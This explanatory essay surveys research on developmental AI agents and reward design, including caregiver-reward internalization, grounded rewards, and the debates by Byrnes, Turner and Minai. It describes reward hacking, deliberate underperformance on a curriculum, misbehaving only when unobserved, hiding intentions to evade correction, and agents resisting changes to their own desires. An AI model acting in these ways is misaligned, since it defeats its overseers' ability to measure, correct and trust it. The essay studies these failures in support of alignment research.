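A teacher can't stay forever, and an agent that works for approval has no reason to continue once the approval stops. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) demonstrated this with a simulated agent on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent received a penalty of 0.045 for moving forward and none for turning. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. The agent learned to do this, but its performance quickly fell to zero when the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes.

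The agent was responding correctly to its new situation. Ignoring discounting, if the green square is four moves ahead, going there is worth 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 with the caregiver present. Without the caregiver, the trip is worth −0.18, so the agent does better by staying where it is.

Their remedy is a second network that learns to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplies its own predictions when the caregiver is away. The agent's total reward is

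U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, which here is only a penalty for moving. Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this network, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The learned reward also helped the agent in harder grids. After training with one obstacle, the agent practised with five, using only its internal reward. It did significantly better than an agent that had stopped learning, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's real rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explain that predicting a reward can be easier than acting well, because the network has to evaluate only one action in one state, while a policy has to get a series of actions right.

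In another experiment, a boulder blocked a second player's path to the green square, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached the square. The agent learned to move the boulder and continued to help after the caregiver had gone. A human caregiver might more naturally have praised the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, but the paper notes that the agent would then have learned to value moving boulders.

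Specification gaming appeared when the reward network was trained on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while it reached fewer green squares. It had found errors in the network's predictions and was moving in loops to collect the reward those errors produced.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the agent is ready for the caregiver to leave when one more piece of feedback would no longer be worth giving. In their experiments, each doubling of the amount of feedback cut the network's squared prediction error about tenfold. But a low average error is only limited reassurance, because it was measured in situations like those in training, and an agent that maximises its internal reward will seek out situations where the network's predictions are too high.

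The caregiver was a programmed rule that checked for the green square, so strictly speaking it was a success criterion. The experiments show how an agent can keep applying a criterion after its source is gone, but not how it could act without one.

### Growing up among people

Real caregivers talk, point, help and object, and an agent would have to understand all of this to learn from them. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) propose that robots should acquire the abilities this requires in roughly the order children do. The robot would begin with innate abilities, develop others by acting on its surroundings, and learn the rest from people.

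In one example, a toddler named Macer runs over to open a closet door for his father, whose arms are full of presents. To do the same, a robot would have to recognise that the father wants to put the presents in the closet, that he needs both hands to hold them, and that his plan will fail without help, but nobody would have to write a reward for opening closets.

Stefik and Price acknowledge that existing developmental systems do not surpass children younger than toddlers. The remaining gaps include nonverbal communication, speech, and reading and writing, and a robot that stops developing at that stage never learns what people could teach it. A designer could now fill much of the gap with a language model, but the robot would then inherit goals from the model's training, as Eko did. The abilities Stefik and Price list for Macer concern what he understands about his father, and a robot could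 understand the same things but still go back to its blocks.

### Rewards measured in the world

David Silver, who led the development of the game-playing program AlphaZero, also takes infants as a model. In a talk that Physics World reported, he showed a sped-up video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down to offer a different perspective on how a system might learn. But *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes keeping reward and changing where it comes from. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog article *Era of Experience* (2026).

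Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on "prejudgement", where a person rates an action without seeing its consequences. An expert who scores cake recipes without tasting the cakes will never reward a good recipe that looks wrong. They propose grounded rewards, which measure an action's consequences, such as how tasty someone found the cake, exam results, heart rate, energy consumption or profit.

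No single signal of this kind covers everything a user might want, so they suggest that a neural network should choose and combine the signals. In a simple version, the reward would be

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a measured signal and each w is a weight. A user who asks to get fitter might receive an assistant whose reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the weights. The agent maximises r, while an outer process adjusts r to increase the user's satisfaction. Singh and colleagues' search for rewards has the same two levels, with an evolutionary fitness score in place of the user.

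The weak point is the link between a measurement and what the user cares about. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, imagines a fitness assistant that attaches the user's step counter to a paint shaker. Suppose the reward is the number of steps in thousands plus the hours slept. If the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps seven hours, the assistant gets 15 points. If the user sleeps the same amount but the shaker registers two steps a second for 16 hours, the counter reads 115,200 and the assistant gets about 122 points.

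When the user complains, the system can reduce the weight on steps to zero, but the assistant can then increase the hours of sleep by drugging the user. Byrnes calls the set of possible weightings a "snake pit" because if every one of them leads to dangerous behaviour, choosing among them in a sophisticated way doesn't help. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the assistant a reason to force the user to report being satisfied.

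Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. They argue that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error, so that a system told to make paperclips would change its behavior at the first signs of human concern, but they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that they don't explain which signals should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict.

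Byrnes accepts that correction by trial and error works well today, but he expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to evade correction, for example by hiding its intentions. So the disagreement is mainly about highly capable agents, for which neither side has experimental evidence. Byrnes also limits his argument to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks language models are different because they inherit many of their tendencies from people.

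Byrnes also gives a reason to doubt that understanding people would make such an agent considerate. Someone who sees Ahmed standing in a queue learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing is how to get it, but this gives them a reason to join the queue only if they already like ice cream. Most people also want to fit in and be kind, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. A robot in Macer's place would need similar drives, and nobody yet knows how to program them.

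### How closely desires should follow reward

If an agent exploits every error in its reward, a designer might try to stop it from learning the reward so well. Byrnes (2025) examines this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He distinguishes learning about the world, which has to continue, from "sculpting", in which reward gradually shapes what the agent wants. An over-sculpted agent's desires fit the reward so closely that they include its errors.

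A designer can avoid this by stopping the second process, but an under-sculpted agent has other problems. Its desires depend on what it happened to experience first, a problem similar to the persistence of early goals in Brown and Young's agents. It also has to apply those desires to things it never encountered while they were forming. If the office robot's liking for helping staff stops changing in its first month, the robot will have to decide whether that liking extends to visitors, burglars and other robots.

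An agent might also stop its own desires from changing. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them, and a robot with enough foresight could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. Designers would welcome this if they liked the robot's desires. If they didn't, it would prevent them from correcting the robot.

Byrnes thinks human compassion works by selectively pausing some of this learning. The brain learns what other people's suffering is like while they are present. When nobody is there, the learning stops but the learned response continues, so people can feel bad about someone far away. *Reward Function Design* (2025), his collection of notes on the subject, gives a simpler example. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. The brain needs a learned signal that stays unpleasant while the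 spider is nearby but out of sight.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's reward network also stops learning when the caregiver leaves, but it keeps producing rewards. This arrangement can fail because the policy is still learning from those rewards. In their failed run, the policy found the network's errors and over-fit to them. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution, and describes the choice between the two dangers as "pick your poison".

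Byrnes puts some of his hope in rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking as well as what it does. Curiosity and learning progress are both rewards of this kind. But he says curiosity makes misalignment worse, presumably because it gives an agent interests of its own without any concern for people. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

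Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, questions whether agents come to want reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations for recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin get stronger, because they were active when the reward arrived. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but its earlier actions were not aimed at pressing it. It may even avoid pressing the button, since it could foresee that doing so would make it care less about rubbish.

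Turner makes much the same comparison with evolution as Langosco and colleagues do. If he is right, an agent trained on an ordinary reward also forms its own goals, which the designer's reward influences but does not determine. The CoinRun agent that ran to the wall is an example. Developmental agents would then differ less from other agents than their designers suppose. Turner thinks designers should worry less about finding a reward that is safe to maximise and more about which habits of thought each reward strengthens.

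A later note restricts Turner's argument to a family of methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. Turner also allows that some algorithms might produce agents that do pursue reward. Ernest is probably a different kind of exception, because it looks up its valences every time it makes a choice. A designer who gives an agent like Ernest the wrong valences can expect it to pursue exactly what those valences specify.

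Byrnes and Turner disagree about which outcome is more likely. Byrnes expects that an agent that keeps learning will move steadily towards whatever earns reward, including loopholes. Turner expects it to become attached earlier to things that accompanied reward, and then to protect them. On Turner's view, a designer can strongly influence the agent by choosing its early surroundings, but the example of the agent that likes sweet things showed that this influence is hard to use well.

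### Self-formed goals and fixed objectives

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that an agent with general intelligence can't be fully safe, even in principle. To be useful as a waiter or a nursing-home attendant, a robot would need autonomy, creativity, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue goals it generates itself. These qualities would also allow it to deceive and disobey. Any "factory settings" for good behaviour could weaken as the robot learned, or the robot could deliberately discard them.

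Minai also argues from affordances, the possibilities for action that a body gives an agent. Because a robot's affordances differ from a person's, Minai expects the two to lack a shared framework for agreeing on values, much as people and other animals lack one. Minai therefore proposes the lower standard that people apply to well-behaved humans and trained animals, which is that almost everyone affected should find the agent's behaviour acceptable almost always.

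This standard is realistic for a single robot but less reassuring for many. If a robot makes 1,000 decisions a day and 99.9 per cent of them are acceptable, it makes one unacceptable decision a day. Together, 100,000 copies would make 100,000 a day. Many of these could be the same mistake because the copies share a design, whereas human misbehaviour is usually more varied.

The opposing view is that a fixed objective is more dangerous. Silver and Sutton argue that a system whose behaviour never changes becomes badly suited to its surroundings when equipment fails or a pandemic changes how people live. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was causing distress and stop. A mixture of drives may also be safer than one unlimited objective. A robot with a target charge for its battery gains nothing by collecting more electricity than that, whereas a robot told to maximise paperclips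 always gains by making more.

Both sides accept that nobody can write a complete objective. Minai says so explicitly, using the paperclip example as support. They disagree about whether letting the agent's goals change reduces the problem. It does if people's reactions cause the changes and the agent responds to the reactions themselves rather than to a measurement it can manipulate. Silver and Sutton concede that long periods of independent action give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make agents harder to interpret.

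Whether people can still correct an agent probably matters more than whether its goals are fixed. A fixed objective gives people something to compare the agent's behaviour with, and if the goals keep changing, people may not know what the agent is pursuing until it acts. But a written objective does not protect people if the agent can prevent them from revising it. Minai's view is discouraging about the prospects for correction, because it places self-preservation at the root of the drives that any generally intelligent agent would have.

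### Where specification gaming reappears

A designer who stops writing task rewards still has to write or choose other things, and an agent can satisfy each of them in an unwanted way. The office robot could do this with at least four of them.

| What the designer sets | What the designer hopes for | What the robot could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A drive for changes in its own competence | A growing range of skills | Let its docking get worse, then relearn it |
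| A goal space of camera images | Arrival at the charger | Stop in front of a poster of the charger |
| A curriculum that gets harder after success | Longer and longer deliveries | Fail now and then to keep the easy ones |
| Praise and scolding from staff | Considerate behaviour | Misbehave when nobody is watching |

A robot rewarded for learning progress can gain reward by getting worse at a task and then relearning it, if progress is measured as the size of the change in success in either direction. Suppose its docking success falls from 90 to 30 per cent and then returns to 90 per cent. The robot receives a total reward of 1.2 but ends up no better at docking. If the reward is instead the change itself, counting losses as negative, the loss of 0.6 cancels the later gain. Many agents use progress only to choose what to practise, which leaves less opportunity for this loophole than rewarding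 the robot directly for progress.

The curriculum can fail even when the reward for each delivery is correct. Suppose the robot earns 1 per successful delivery, succeeds at 95 per cent of easy deliveries and 40 per cent of hard ones, and the program moves it to hard ones after ten successes in a row. If it always tries its best, it will soon average 0.4 per delivery, at least until it improves. If it deliberately fails every tenth easy delivery, it never moves up and averages 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The robot could learn this habit from a few accidental failures at the right moments, without understanding the program.

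Approval may be the hardest of the four to repair. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the reward can respond only to lies that somebody detects. The same is true for the robot that unplugs other robots to get at their chargers. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each unplugging and −10 for each scolding. If staff see one unplugging in five, its average reward per unplugging is 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, and it has a reason to stop. At night, when staff see only one in fifty, the average is 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.8, and it has a reason to continue. If it unplugged robots only at night, staff would notice that the daytime unplugging had stopped and might well praise the robot for it.
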